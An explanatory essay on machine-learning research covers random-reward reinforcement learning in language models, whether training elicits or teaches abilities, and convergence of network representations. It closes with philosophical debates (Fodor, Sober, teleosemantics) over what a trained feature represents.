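Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to how good the model already is. Suppose a model writes 16 answers and a coin flip decides whether each one is rewarded. If 4 answers are right, about 6 wrong ones are rewarded. If 12 are right, about 2 wrong ones are. Misplaced rewards do less damage to the stronger model, which Chen and colleagues argue makes it more likely to improve. They report gains in the Llama and QwQ families too, which is evidence that contamination of Qwen isn't the only cause. But they also cite work by Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards don't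 consistently help and can make reasoning worse.

Limited damage from random rewards could explain why a strong model doesn't get worse. It is less clear why the model would improve, since a coin flip is as likely to reward a wrong answer as a right one. If accuracy were all that mattered, two models trained on the same answers and rewards should respond alike, and Mao and colleagues could test this.

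### Was the starting score too low?

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including the one by Shao and colleagues. They concluded that most had underreported how well the models did before training, which casts doubt on the reported gains. Better prompts, sampling settings or ways of extracting answers from the text would have raised the starting scores without changing the weights. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the original model in a proper evaluation.

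Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards* gives the disputed starting scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as 49.4% and 64.3%. If the higher score is right and the scores after training stand, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from true rewards shrinks from 29.1 to 14.2. The gain from random rewards would then be less than half the gain from true rewards, instead of nearly three quarters. These smaller gains may be underestimates, because a better evaluation might also raise the scores after training.

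Shao's group reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the model's performance by 19.4% with no training. A different prompt might therefore have produced most of the random reward's effect.

### Why a coin can't leak the answer key

Mao and colleagues turn the puzzle into a method. If random rewards contain no information about correctness, they can be used to find out what a model is able to do without teaching it the answers. The proof begins with a single reward. For a coin that ignores the question, the answer and everything before them,

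I(R; C | H, X) = 0

Here R is the reward, C is whether the answer is correct, H is the training history so far and X is the question. The formula means that, given H and X, the reward provides no information about correctness.

Suppose coin flips decide the rewards, and we train the same model twice with the same questions and random numbers, but with a true answer key in one run and a scrambled key in the other. Both runs start with the same weights, so they produce the same first answers. The coin flips give those answers the same rewards, so the updated weights are also the same, and this repeats at every step. Both runs end with identical weights, so training can't have added anything specific to the true key.

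The proof doesn't cover what happened before the run, when Mao and colleagues chose some of their settings after an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs that they had scored against correct answers. The proof also doesn't show that the model had the complete ability from the start, since the model can still learn from the questions and its own answers.

Pushes that cancel on average can nevertheless change average behaviour. Suppose a model uses a good method with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and *s* starts at −2.2, so that *p* is 10%. If a coin toss moves *s* up by 1, *p* rises to 23%. If it moves *s* down by 1, *p* falls to 4%. The average is now 13.5%, although the average of *s* hasn't changed. For small steps, the general rule is

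average change in p ≈ ½ × (curvature of p) × (average squared step)

The curvature is positive here because *p* is below 50%. If the model started at 90%, the same coin would lower the average to about 86.5%. Random updates can therefore make a rare behaviour more common or a common one rarer, and whether this helps depends on the behaviours the model starts with.

### Two learners, one set of rewards

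Mao and colleagues compared starting points using OLMo-2, a language model whose developers have published its weights from many stages of training. They took one checkpoint from the end of its general training on text, after 3,896 billion tokens, and another from 5 billion tokens later, when the model had begun training on more carefully selected material, including school maths problems.

Each checkpoint wrote answers to 500 arithmetic questions, and a coin assigned the rewards. Then both checkpoints trained on both sets of answers. For a given set, they received exactly the same text and rewards. The researchers repeated this 16 times and tested the results on 200 new questions:

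| Answers written by | Learner | Start | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

Both learners were rewarded for the same number of wrong answers, so Chen and colleagues' explanation can't by itself account for the difference between them. It might still explain why the later checkpoint's answers led to larger gains. Their theory concerns models that learn from answers they have just written, so this comparison doesn't test it directly.

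The average gains are much less impressive than the best scores. When the later checkpoint learned from the earlier one's answers, nine of its sixteen runs ended below where they started. Without the run that reached 80%, the average final score would be 13.9%, barely above the start. When it learned from its own answers, thirteen of sixteen runs improved. Of the six statistical tests Mao and colleagues planned, only one remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In that test, the later checkpoint changed more than the earlier one, in either direction, when both learned from the earlier one's answers.

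The starting scores also depend on the scoring rule. The earlier checkpoint often answered a question and then made up another, and the main scorer could pick up a number from the made-up one. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the start of a new question, the later checkpoint no longer started ahead. It scored 14.5%, while the earlier one scored 41.5%. Under this rule, random rewards still affected the two checkpoints differently, lowering the earlier one's average score and raising the later one's.

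### Nonsense questions with a maths instruction

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. One version kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and give a final number, while the other used an entirely random prompt. They trained a checkpoint from the end of the later phase 32 times on each version with random rewards, then tested it on real arithmetic problems.

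The checkpoint started at 20.5%, and the best run with the instruction ended at 68.5%. Without the instruction, every recorded score was between 14.5% and 23%. Neither version contained a problem to solve, so the model can't have learned arithmetic from the questions. The instruction may have prompted it to write something like a worked solution, which the coin-flip rewards could then strengthen or weaken.

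The average final score with the instruction was 17.5%, lower than at the start. Four runs gained more than ten points, and eight collapsed to 5% or less. Half of the runs with the instruction moved more than ten points up or down, compared with none without it, a difference far too large to be chance. The difference in runs that gained more than ten points, four against none, could be chance. The instruction therefore made the model easier to change, but not reliably better. This conclusion is qualified because the two versions also drew on somewhat different sets of tokens.

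Training on real maths questions worked no better than training on nonsense. The same checkpoint averaged 14% after training on ordinary arithmetic problems with random rewards, and 15 of 32 runs collapsed.

### What picking the best run adds

The best of several runs is evidence that training can reach a certain score. But finding that run requires scoring the runs against the correct answers, which reintroduces the information that the coin-flip rewards excluded. Choosing one of eight runs can add at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, and choosing one of 32 can add at most 5.

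At one of the later checkpoints, eight runs trained with random rewards ended with scores between 3% and 89.5%. Identifying the best run takes only three bits of information. Those bits contain nothing about how to do arithmetic, but without them a user wouldn't know which model to keep.

The average gain avoids this problem, and Mao and colleagues base their formal measure on averages. They define a model's reachability as the highest average score that any permitted training procedure could give it, with a fixed budget and fixed limits on the information supplied. The average score after random-reward training is therefore a lower limit on what is reachable without correct answers. Across twelve checkpoints in the later phase, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded ten points at only three.

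High scores also didn't always come with the requested format. In the main series of arithmetic runs, 15 random-reward runs ended at 50% or more. All 15 fell below 50% when scoring required a separate, specially marked answer line, and 11 of them scored 0. A model can do the sum correctly but leave out the marker, as one run did when it worked out the change from $84 for $24 worth of goods. The gains are therefore evidence of more correct numbers in the text, but not of a general improvement in following the task.

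### Eliciting and acquiring

Training can either elicit an ability that a model already has or help it acquire a new one. Lambert thinks the Qwen results support what he calls the elicitation theory of post-training, the idea that training after the main phase on text mostly extracts useful behaviours the model already has.

A gain from random rewards is good evidence of elicitation, at least as far as the reward is concerned, because the reward contained no information about which answers were correct. In Shao and colleagues' results, true rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points, but the information in true rewards may explain more of the gain than that difference. With true rewards, answers in code may become more common because they are more often right. The information in the reward would then explain the change, even though random rewards could have produced a similar one by another route.

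OLMo-2's development gives a better idea of what a true reward can add. Mao and colleagues trained many of its checkpoints with both kinds of reward:

| Checkpoint | Average gain, true rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| 3,896 billion tokens | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |

At first even correct verdicts had almost no effect, presumably because the model produced too few right answers for them to reward. By the end of general training they had a very large effect and random verdicts still had little, so the gain here depended on the information in the reward. It is less clear that the reward taught arithmetic, because a large part of the 79.5-point gain could come from learning to stop after the answer. This checkpoint started at 2.5% under the main scorer but at 41.5% when the scorer ignored invented questions.

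A model's current score also poorly predicts what a reward can elicit. Checkpoints at 462 billion and 839 billion tokens both scored 3.5%. After the same training with true rewards, the first averaged about 5% and the second about 31%. With only four runs each, the exact difference is uncertain, but the model seems to have developed something useful between the two checkpoints that didn't show in its usual answers.

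Researchers can look for hidden abilities by letting the untrained model try a problem many times. If it solves the problem in 5% of attempts, it has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 tries. Yue and colleagues (2025), cited by Mao and colleagues, found that trained models can do better with few attempts, while the original model solves a wider range of problems with many. This suggests that reward made successful answers more frequent without adding new ones. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a long enough series of guesses will sometimes succeed by luck.

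The distinction is also less sharp if knowledge means usable information. A method that works once in twenty attempts is of little use to someone who asks once, so training that makes it dependable increases what the model knows in that sense. Mao and colleagues allow that the change may be as shallow as a better way of choosing the next word. They count even that as a capability, though not as proof of the consistency expected of knowledge.

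The small scale of the experiments may also explain why reward seems only to elicit what a model already knows. Lambert expects reinforcement learning with far more computing power to teach new behaviours. He quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who points to DeepMind's Go and chess programs as systems that gained new knowledge from reward and sees no structural reason why language models couldn't. AlphaZero is a fair example, since its random starting weights contained no knowledge of chess. But it also had the rules, a search algorithm and millions of games against itself, so it shows that reward can contribute to new knowledge, not that rewarding a language model for its answers will do so.

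## Whether one signal leads to one internal solution

When DeepMind's researchers trained AlphaZero a second time, the network developed its chess concepts in much the same way as before. This fits the premise that the score favours the internal organisation a system ends up with over the alternatives. Systems trained on the same signal should come to share any feature that the signal explains. If they earn the same score with different features, the score can't explain why a particular system has the features it does.

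Two runs can agree for reasons other than the training signal. Both runs of AlphaZero had the same rules, search and architecture, and any of these could have produced the match. Runs can also differ in ways that don't matter. The two-weight network ended near 1 and 1 from one start and near −1 and −1 from another, though it had learned the same thing both times. Testing whether one signal leads to one internal solution therefore requires a way of comparing networks that ignores such differences.

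### How to compare two networks

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs and compare how whole layers respond. Comparing them unit by unit doesn't work, because two hidden units can swap places, keeping all their connections, without changing the network's outputs.

A linear probe, like those McGrath and colleagues trained on AlphaZero's layers, tests for one quantity at a time, such as an object's size, and researchers have to train it on the right answers. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out that this training can make it unclear whether the information lies in the agent, in the probe or in the two together.

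Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers without singling out a quantity. The first step is to subtract each unit's average activity. Then, for every pair of inputs, multiply each unit's responses to the two inputs and add up the products over the layer. This gives a table K of similarities between inputs for one network and a table L for the other. Their alignment is

CKA = ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(ΣKᵢⱼ² · ΣLᵢⱼ²)

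where the sums run over all pairs of inputs *i* and *j*. The result is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other. Swapping units or flipping their signs doesn't affect it.

Suppose four pictures show the four combinations of a round or square object that is light or dark, and each property is coded as +1 or −1. One network has a unit for shape and a unit for brightness. Another has the same two units, but its shape unit responds twice as strongly. A probe could read both properties perfectly from either network, yet their CKA is only 0.86.

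CKA can also overstate how similar two networks are. If one network responds to shape three times as strongly as to brightness, and another responds to shape alone, their CKA is 0.99, although the second network contains no information about brightness.

Neither measure shows whether a network uses the information. To test this, researchers can connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and check whether the combined network still works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes this method, model stitching, as a rigorous test of whether two networks' representations are interchangeable.

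### When labels force a network to recover the causes

In an idealised setting, success at classification leaves a network little choice about what it represents. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, suppose that every picture comes from a few hidden factors, such as an object's size and position. They prove that the output of the network's last layer before the classifier is then a linear function of those factors, so a linear probe could read each factor exactly. The proof assumes that:

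- the factors of each picture form a point *z* on a sphere in *d* dimensions, and each class has a centre *v* on that sphere
- the points of a class cluster around its centre, with a density proportional to e^(κv·z), where κ sets how tightly they cluster
- the centres are spread out enough that every point in the space is a weighted sum of them with weights that add up to 1, which takes at least d + 1 classes
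- the picture changes continuously with the factors, and different factors never produce the same picture
- the network has a continuous encoder with *d* outputs, followed by a linear classifier, and training reaches the lowest possible loss

At the lowest loss, the network's probabilities for the classes equal the true ones. Dividing the probability of class *i* by that of class *k* and taking the logarithm gives

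β(wᵢ − wₖ) · h(z) = κ(vᵢ − vₖ) · z

Here h(z) is the encoder's output, wᵢ holds the classifier's weights for class *i*, and β is a scale that the network learns. The right-hand side is linear in the factors. If the differences between class centres cover every direction, the equation holds only if *h* is linear too.

The cat classifier has too few classes for this. Suppose the factors form a point on a circle, with cats clustered around the rightmost point and everything else around the leftmost, and both classes are equally common. The probability of "cat" then depends only on how far to the right a point lies, so a network can reach the lowest loss whether it keeps or discards the point's height. If there were a third class clustered around the top, a network would have to use the height to reach the lowest loss.

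Reizinger and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data. With five dimensions and 100 classes, a linear map from the trained network recovered 99.8% of the variation in the true factors. This fell to 82.1% with 20 dimensions, and to 65.5% when the points in each class were clustered much more tightly. On computer-generated scenes, a convolutional network trained only to name an object's category also encoded its size. A linear prediction from the network's activity had a correlation of 0.99 with the true size, compared with 0.21 for a prediction from the pixels.

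The evidence from photographs is less direct because nobody knows their true factors, so Reizinger and colleagues used properties that people had annotated. They decoded most of these from ImageNet classifiers at better than chance, but also decoded a few from untrained networks.

The theorem supports the premise for what information the networks learn, but not for exactly how they arrange it. A linear function can mix the factors or stretch one of them, so two networks could both satisfy the theorem and still have a CKA of 0.86. The meaning of the labels also matters less than one might expect, since recovery was nearly as good when every training example had its own label instead of a class label. Reizinger and colleagues conclude that an "(almost) arbitrary classification task" is enough, as long as the data have the assumed structure.

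### Why agents with many goals contain a model

Richens and colleagues prove a similar result for agents. They use "world model" to mean an estimate of the probability that a given action in one state leads to another state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also apply the term to video generators and learned simulators.

Their theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other and have at least two actions, and the transition probabilities must not change over time. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals or a choice between such sequences, and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

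To see how an agent's choices reveal a model, suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate 70% of the time. Before pulling it ten times, the agent must choose a goal by pressing a button. The blue button means the gate must open at most *k* times, and the red one means it must open more than *k* times. If *k* is 6, the red goal has a 65% chance of success, so an optimal agent presses red. If *k* is 7, the blue goal has a 62% chance, so it presses blue. Because the agent switches to blue when *k* reaches 7 out of ten pulls, an observer can estimate the gate's chance of opening as 0.7 without looking inside the agent.

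For the general case, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and *n* is 101, the estimate is within 0.07 of the truth. The estimate is more accurate for longer goals. For rare events, the error can be large compared with the probability itself, so an imperfect agent may not need to learn about them.

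By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent only has to meet goals right after its first action, it can be optimal even though nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything and to agents that choose at random. His bound for random agents requires δ to be below ½ and allows larger errors. He also shows that an agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

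AlphaZero's training signal doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because it rewarded a single goal, winning. An agent trained on many goals might meet them, and two agents that did would have to contain roughly the same model of a shared environment. But they could be very different inside. One might store the probabilities and plan with them, while the other stored a huge list of the right moves for every goal. If both made the same choices, we could use the theorem to extract the same model from each.

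Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They write that their proof shows that the agent's choices encode a model, but not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the agent represents the probabilities.

### Do different signals lead to the same representation?

A bolder idea is that networks become alike even when their signals and inputs differ. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) report in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that vision models and language models measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways as they get larger. The paper suggests that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal reality.

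If this is right, it supports the idea of a single solution but weakens the case that the training signal explains it. Models trained on image labels and models trained to predict words receive different signals, so a signal that only one group received can't explain what they share. A better explanation would be the world that both the pictures and the texts describe.

Researchers have since disputed how similar the models are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can look more alike for purely statistical reasons, one of which is that their layers are wider. With 1,000 inputs, two layers of unrelated random activity have an expected CKA of about 0.09 if each layer has 100 units and about 0.5 if each has 1,000 units.

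Depth creates a similar problem. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. The best score tends to be higher with more pairs, by chance alone.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling. They randomly re-pair the two models' responses, recompute the whole comparison many times, and count only similarity above what the shuffled versions typically produce. After this correction, the growth in CKA with model size largely disappeared, but agreement about nearest neighbours remained. This agreement is the fraction of an item's *k* nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its *k* nearest neighbours in the other, averaged over all items. For *n* items, the fraction expected by chance is only k/(n − 1), whatever the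 width of the models.

Two models can give items the same nearest neighbours but place them at different distances. If one model places a cat at 0, a lynx at 1 and a truck at 3, and another places them at 0, 1 and 30, every item has the same nearest neighbour in both. Gröger and colleagues found that models matched on neighbours but not on local distances. They propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other.

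The reasons for the difference are still disputed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the results don't simply contrast local with global structure. In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues reported in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for choosing the best match across layers can itself remove the growth in CKA. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

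Some of the similarity between models may exist before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports that models with random weights were more alike than trained ones. It attributes a substantial part of the similarity to shared architecture. The trained models were alike mainly in the layers that process the input, and most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. So when models converge, their success may not be the cause.

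Other critics accept the shared structure but object to describing it as a representation of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) calls the Platonic reading unmotivated, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence alone doesn't show what the models represent.

### Networks with different pasts

These comparisons involve models that differ in many ways at once. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, varies only the order of training. He trained pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST's handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started with identical weights. One trained on the digits 0 to 4 for ten passes through the data, then on 5 to 9 for another ten. The other trained on the two groups in reverse order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence.

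Mutlu counted a pair as matched when both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Of 20 pairs, 16 met this standard within 10,000 updates of the shared training. He measured how much the two networks' internal representations differed by averaging the CKA at two layers and subtracting it from 1, so identical representations would score 0. The matched pairs averaged 0.139, and the two networks in a pair gave different answers to about 3.1% of the images.

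More training on the same data might be expected to remove the difference, so Mutlu continued the shared phase to 50,000 updates with five pairs:

| Shared updates | Average difference in representation |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.153 |
| 25,000 | 0.163 |
| 50,000 | 0.190 |

By the end, the accuracies differed by only 0.18 points on average. Five pairs are too few to establish that the difference grows, but it showed no sign of shrinking.

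A CKA gap of 0.139 doesn't mean that the networks learned different things, since doubling the strength of one feature in the example with shapes and brightness produced a gap of 0.14. Mutlu's probes fit this reading. When he trained new classifiers on the frozen representations with 500 examples of each digit, accuracy differed by only 0.09 points between the two histories. With 50 examples of each, the difference was 0.58 points, so the arrangement of the information may affect how quickly a network can learn something new.

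The labels arrived in a different order for the two networks, so one could argue that they didn't have the same signal. Mutlu's version with rotated digits helps answer this objection, because both early phases contained all ten digits, upright in one and turned by 90 degrees in the other. Only the order of the orientations changed, but the matched pairs still differed by 0.162. That difference seems to come more from the history of the inputs than from the labels.

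The choice of unit also seemed to have an effect. When an ordinary rectified unit's total input is negative, its output and slope are both 0, so the error can't change its weights. Mutlu tried units with a slight slope in that range. After 50,000 updates, the average difference was 0.115, compared with 0.155 for ordinary units at the same learning rate. The difference was smaller in all five pairs, but the standard tests were not significant. Units that have stopped responding may therefore preserve some effects of a network's past.

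The study's main weakness is that Mutlu didn't measure how far two networks diverge when only their random starting weights differ. This makes it hard to judge whether 0.139 is a large effect of history or a typical gap between two networks. He also used only one small architecture and simple images.

### Why order can affect strength

The two-weight network shows how a difference in strength can persist. Its first weight sets how strongly the hidden unit responds. When both weights started at 0.1, they ended near 1. If earlier training has left them at 2 and 0 instead, gradient descent with small steps takes them to about 2.06 and 0.49. The output is correct and the loss is 0 in both cases, but the hidden unit responds about twice as strongly in the second. Since the gradient is now zero, further training on the same task won't change that difference.

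In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found such biases in larger networks. They trained networks to output several features of each input and tried to give every feature the same role in the task. The networks learned all the features well, but those that were simpler or learned earlier tended to take up more of the representation.

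This is a problem when judging a feature's importance by how much activity it accounts for. A feature may dominate a layer because it was easy to learn, while an equally important one accounts for little. The same problem affects comparisons by CKA, which gives most weight to the strongest features. Two networks may look alike because both learned the same simple feature early, even if they handle the harder features differently.

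### Grid cells and the choice of target

Sometimes the question is whether a feature appears at all. Grid cells are brain cells that each fire when an animal is at any of many places arranged in a hexagonal pattern across the floor. Researchers have proposed that these cells help an animal track its location by adding up its movements, a process called path integration. If grid cells are the best solution to this task, networks trained on it should develop them too.

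Some training signals do lead to one internal solution. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) reviews several models that developed grid cells. In one group of them, the requirement to encode position efficiently was enough to produce hexagonal patterns, but the patterns of different cells pointed in different directions. Adding path integration aligned them. The review also notes how much some designers built in. One model, for example, had separate modules from the start, although modules are among the things such models are supposed to explain.

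*Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reported grid cells in networks that navigate by sight and similar patterns in networks with non-spatial tasks. But its abstract includes the condition "under a proper setting of training parameters", and the argument depends heavily on how many settings count as proper.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) examined this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* by training large numbers of networks on path integration with different architectures and settings. Many networks learned to track position well without developing grid cells. Whether grid cells appeared depended strongly on how the experimenters encoded the position the network had to report. They appeared with one encoding that used artificial place cells, each with a peak of activity at one location and a dip around it, but only if the peaks had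 a suitable width.

These target outputs are part of the training signal, so the result is compatible with the signal having an effect, but it shows that "keep track of your position" is too vague a description of the signal to explain grid cells. Two coordinates and a set of place cells can specify the same position, but learning to output one is a different problem from learning to output the other. As with sparse coding, when researchers adjust the set-up until it matches the brain, their existing knowledge of the brain also contributes to the result.

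### One picture, two kinds of network

Networks that produce the same output can also differ greatly in how ordered they are internally. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied small networks that draw pictures. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces a full picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program made random variations of the networks behind them. Over many rounds, this produced recognisable images such as a skull.

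Kumar and colleagues then trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. The outputs looked the same, but the networks were organised differently inside. In the network from Picbreeder, the units divided the skull into sensible parts, and changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth. In the trained network, the parts were scattered over many units, and changing a weight usually distorted the picture in a meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues call this organisation fractured and entangled.

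A score that compares only the pixels can't distinguish the two networks, because both draw the same picture. Their training signals differed, though. Gradient descent was used to match a finished picture, while the visitors to Picbreeder had no fixed target and changed their minds along the way. The learning rules and the number of intermediate pictures also differed. The comparison is therefore good evidence that an output doesn't determine the organisation behind it, but it doesn't show what made the Picbreeder networks orderly. It also involves small networks and an unusual task, so large models might be less disordered.

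### Usefulness without history

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, argues that researchers too often explain a feature by what it does in the finished network. In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), she compares this to explaining animals without evolution. Europeans once thought that a cuckoo's egg in another bird's nest honoured the host. This explanation fit what people saw, but the evolutionary history of the two species supports the view that the cuckoo is a parasite.

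A feature can similarly be left over from an earlier stage of training, or be a side effect like the spandrels of St Mark's. To tell these apart, researchers have to record when the feature appears during training and test what the network uses it for at that time. This point is close to Turner's reply to Christiano about lower loss, but it applies even when removing the feature would make the network perform worse.

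Training history matters less when every successful solution must include the same information. In the example with three classes on a circle, no network can reach the lowest loss without encoding the height of the points. If a network reached that loss, we can therefore infer that it encodes the height, even if we know nothing about its training steps. We still can't infer how strongly it encodes the height or in which units, so Saphra's advice applies to those details.

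### Which features converge

Different training runs are most likely to converge on information the task requires, but they also converge on some features that aren't necessary, so convergence is not a reliable sign that a feature is useful. For example, first-layer filters trained from different starting weights ended up with nearly the same energy profile, although frozen random filters worked about as well.

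The details that vary are mostly those the loss does not constrain: a weight's sign, which unit performs which function, and how strongly a layer responds to each feature. In the drawing networks, even the way functions were divided among units varied. Neighbour relations are an intermediate case, since large models increasingly share them but the distances may still differ.

When networks converge on a feature, researchers also have to change the signal and see whether the feature changes before they can attribute it to the signal. Grid cells partly pass this test, because a different training target can prevent them from forming. Cao, Kyriakides and Vrasidas (2026), in *Different representation learning objectives recover distinct latent structures*, report a small example from questionnaires about 757 pairs of teachers and preschool children. They trained a network to match each child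 with the right teacher, then trained the same architecture to predict the children's behaviour as well. With the added objective, the network's representation reflected behavioural groups among the children more clearly, but the network became worse at matching. The objective explains which structure the network favoured, but both structures were already present in the questionnaire answers.

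## Whether the signal settles what a feature represents

An edge unit in the cat classifier might represent an object's boundary, a step in brightness, or whatever helps to tell cats from everything else. Suppose the three always coincide in the training photographs, so that every step in brightness in the unit's input is part of an object's outline, and every such outline is a sign of a cat.

Training then takes exactly the same course under all three descriptions, because each change to the filter depends on the pixels and the error, not on how anyone describes the patch. Only new pictures could separate the descriptions:

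| New picture | Step in brightness | Object's boundary | Sign of a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shadow on a bare wall | yes | no | no |
| The outline of a lamp | yes | yes | no |
| A black cat on an equally black sofa | no | yes | yes |

A first-layer unit will respond to the shadow and the lamp but not to the black cat. This suggests that it represents a step in brightness, but it might instead represent boundaries and respond to the shadow in error, just as a person can mistake a shadow for a kerb. To find out what the unit represents, we need to know which of its responses are errors.

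### Flies and pellets

Philosophers have long discussed the same problem in frogs. A frog snaps its tongue at passing flies, and some state in its brain triggers the snap. Bergman lists the obvious candidates for what this state represents: a fly, food, or just a small, dark, moving object. A pellet from an air gun may well trigger the state too, but few people would say the state represents pellets.

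If a state represented whatever causes it, the frog's state would mean "fly or pellet", and a frog that swallowed a pellet would have made no mistake. Anything else that triggered the state would also become part of its meaning, so error would be impossible. Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, popularized this as the disjunction problem.

In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor argues that even though flies fed the frog's ancestors and pellets didn't, it doesn't follow that evolution selected the state for catching flies. If all the "ambient black nuisances" in the frog's habitat are flies, and all the flies are ambient black nuisances, then a frog that catches nuisances eats the same meals as a frog that catches flies. "Selected for" behaves like "believes that" in this respect. Someone can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does, although they are the same man.

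The same argument applies to the edge unit. What it represents has to be narrower than the set of things that activate it, or the unit could never be wrong. But the things it might represent always occurred together in training, so the unit would have earned the same score whichever one it detected. The score therefore can't explain why the unit represents one rather than another.

### Selection of and selection for

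Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini turned this into an attack on the theory of natural selection. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, reconstructs their argument for two traits, T and T*, that exactly the same animals have:

1. If there is selection for T but not for T*, certain what-if claims are true, such as "if the traits had come apart, T would have spread and T* would not".
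2. Such claims can be true only if natural selection has a mind, or if there are laws about what it selects for.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws.

It follows that there is never selection for T alone. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini defend premise 4 by pointing out that whether a trait helps an animal depends on countless circumstances. Sober replies that the gravitational pull on the earth also depends on the mass of everything else, yet there are laws of gravity. He thinks biology has plenty of general models that support what-if claims. In Ronald Fisher's model of sex ratios, for example, when a population has too many males, there will be selection for producing daughters under certain conditions. The model may be true by mathematics alone, but Sober says that premise 2 is false if laws have to be empirical, and premise 4 is false if they don't.

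In a reply to critics written for the paperback of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2010) reject some of the stronger views that reviewers attributed to them. They say there is a fact about which of two coinciding traits causes an animal's success, and that science can discover it. They object that the theory of natural selection can't distinguish the cause from the trait that coincides with it. This milder claim applies well to networks, where the score can't distinguish two features that always coincide, but an engineer who examines the network may be able to.

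*From Toys to Games* describes a child's toy that Sober uses to distinguish the property that causes selection from one that merely accompanies it. Balls of different sizes and colours sit in a container with several platforms, and the holes in the platforms get narrower towards the bottom. After a good shake, the smallest balls are at the bottom. If they all happen to be green, the toy has selected green balls, but it has selected them for their size. Colour doesn't affect whether a ball fits through a hole, so a small red ball would also have fallen.

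Sober therefore defines a trait as selected for when having it causes animals to reproduce more successfully. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, and evolution selected animals whose hearts do both. To find out which effect it selected for, a biologist could muffle the noise, or stop the pumping and keep the noise. With two genes that always occur together, researchers can disable one, then the other, then both.

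The reasoning that rules out colour in the toy example also rules out some candidates in a network. If every cat in the training set was ginger but the network receives only grey images, training can't have built the filter because of the colour.

But both candidates for what the frog represents contribute to its success, at different points in the same causal chain. The fly triggers the snap by being small, dark and moving, and the snap is worthwhile because the fly is food. In the cat classifier, a step in brightness activates the edge unit, and the unit's activity helps lower the loss because such steps are connected with cats. Training would not have built the unit in the same way if either link had been missing. Sober's test separates causes from properties that merely accompany them, but it doesn't show which link in a causal chain the unit represents.

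### Four theories of content

Several philosophers agree that history settles a representation's content but disagree about how. Their theories are called teleosemantics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories hold that content depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use the representation. A system's function is usually what natural selection, or another natural process of selection, selected it for.

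Training is a plausible case of such a process. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) considers this idea for language models and notes a crucial difference from natural selection, which is that mutations are random while training adjusts weights in the direction of lower loss. This difference may even help the theory, because backpropagation calculates how much each unit's activity contributed to the loss, and we have no such record for the ancestors of frogs.

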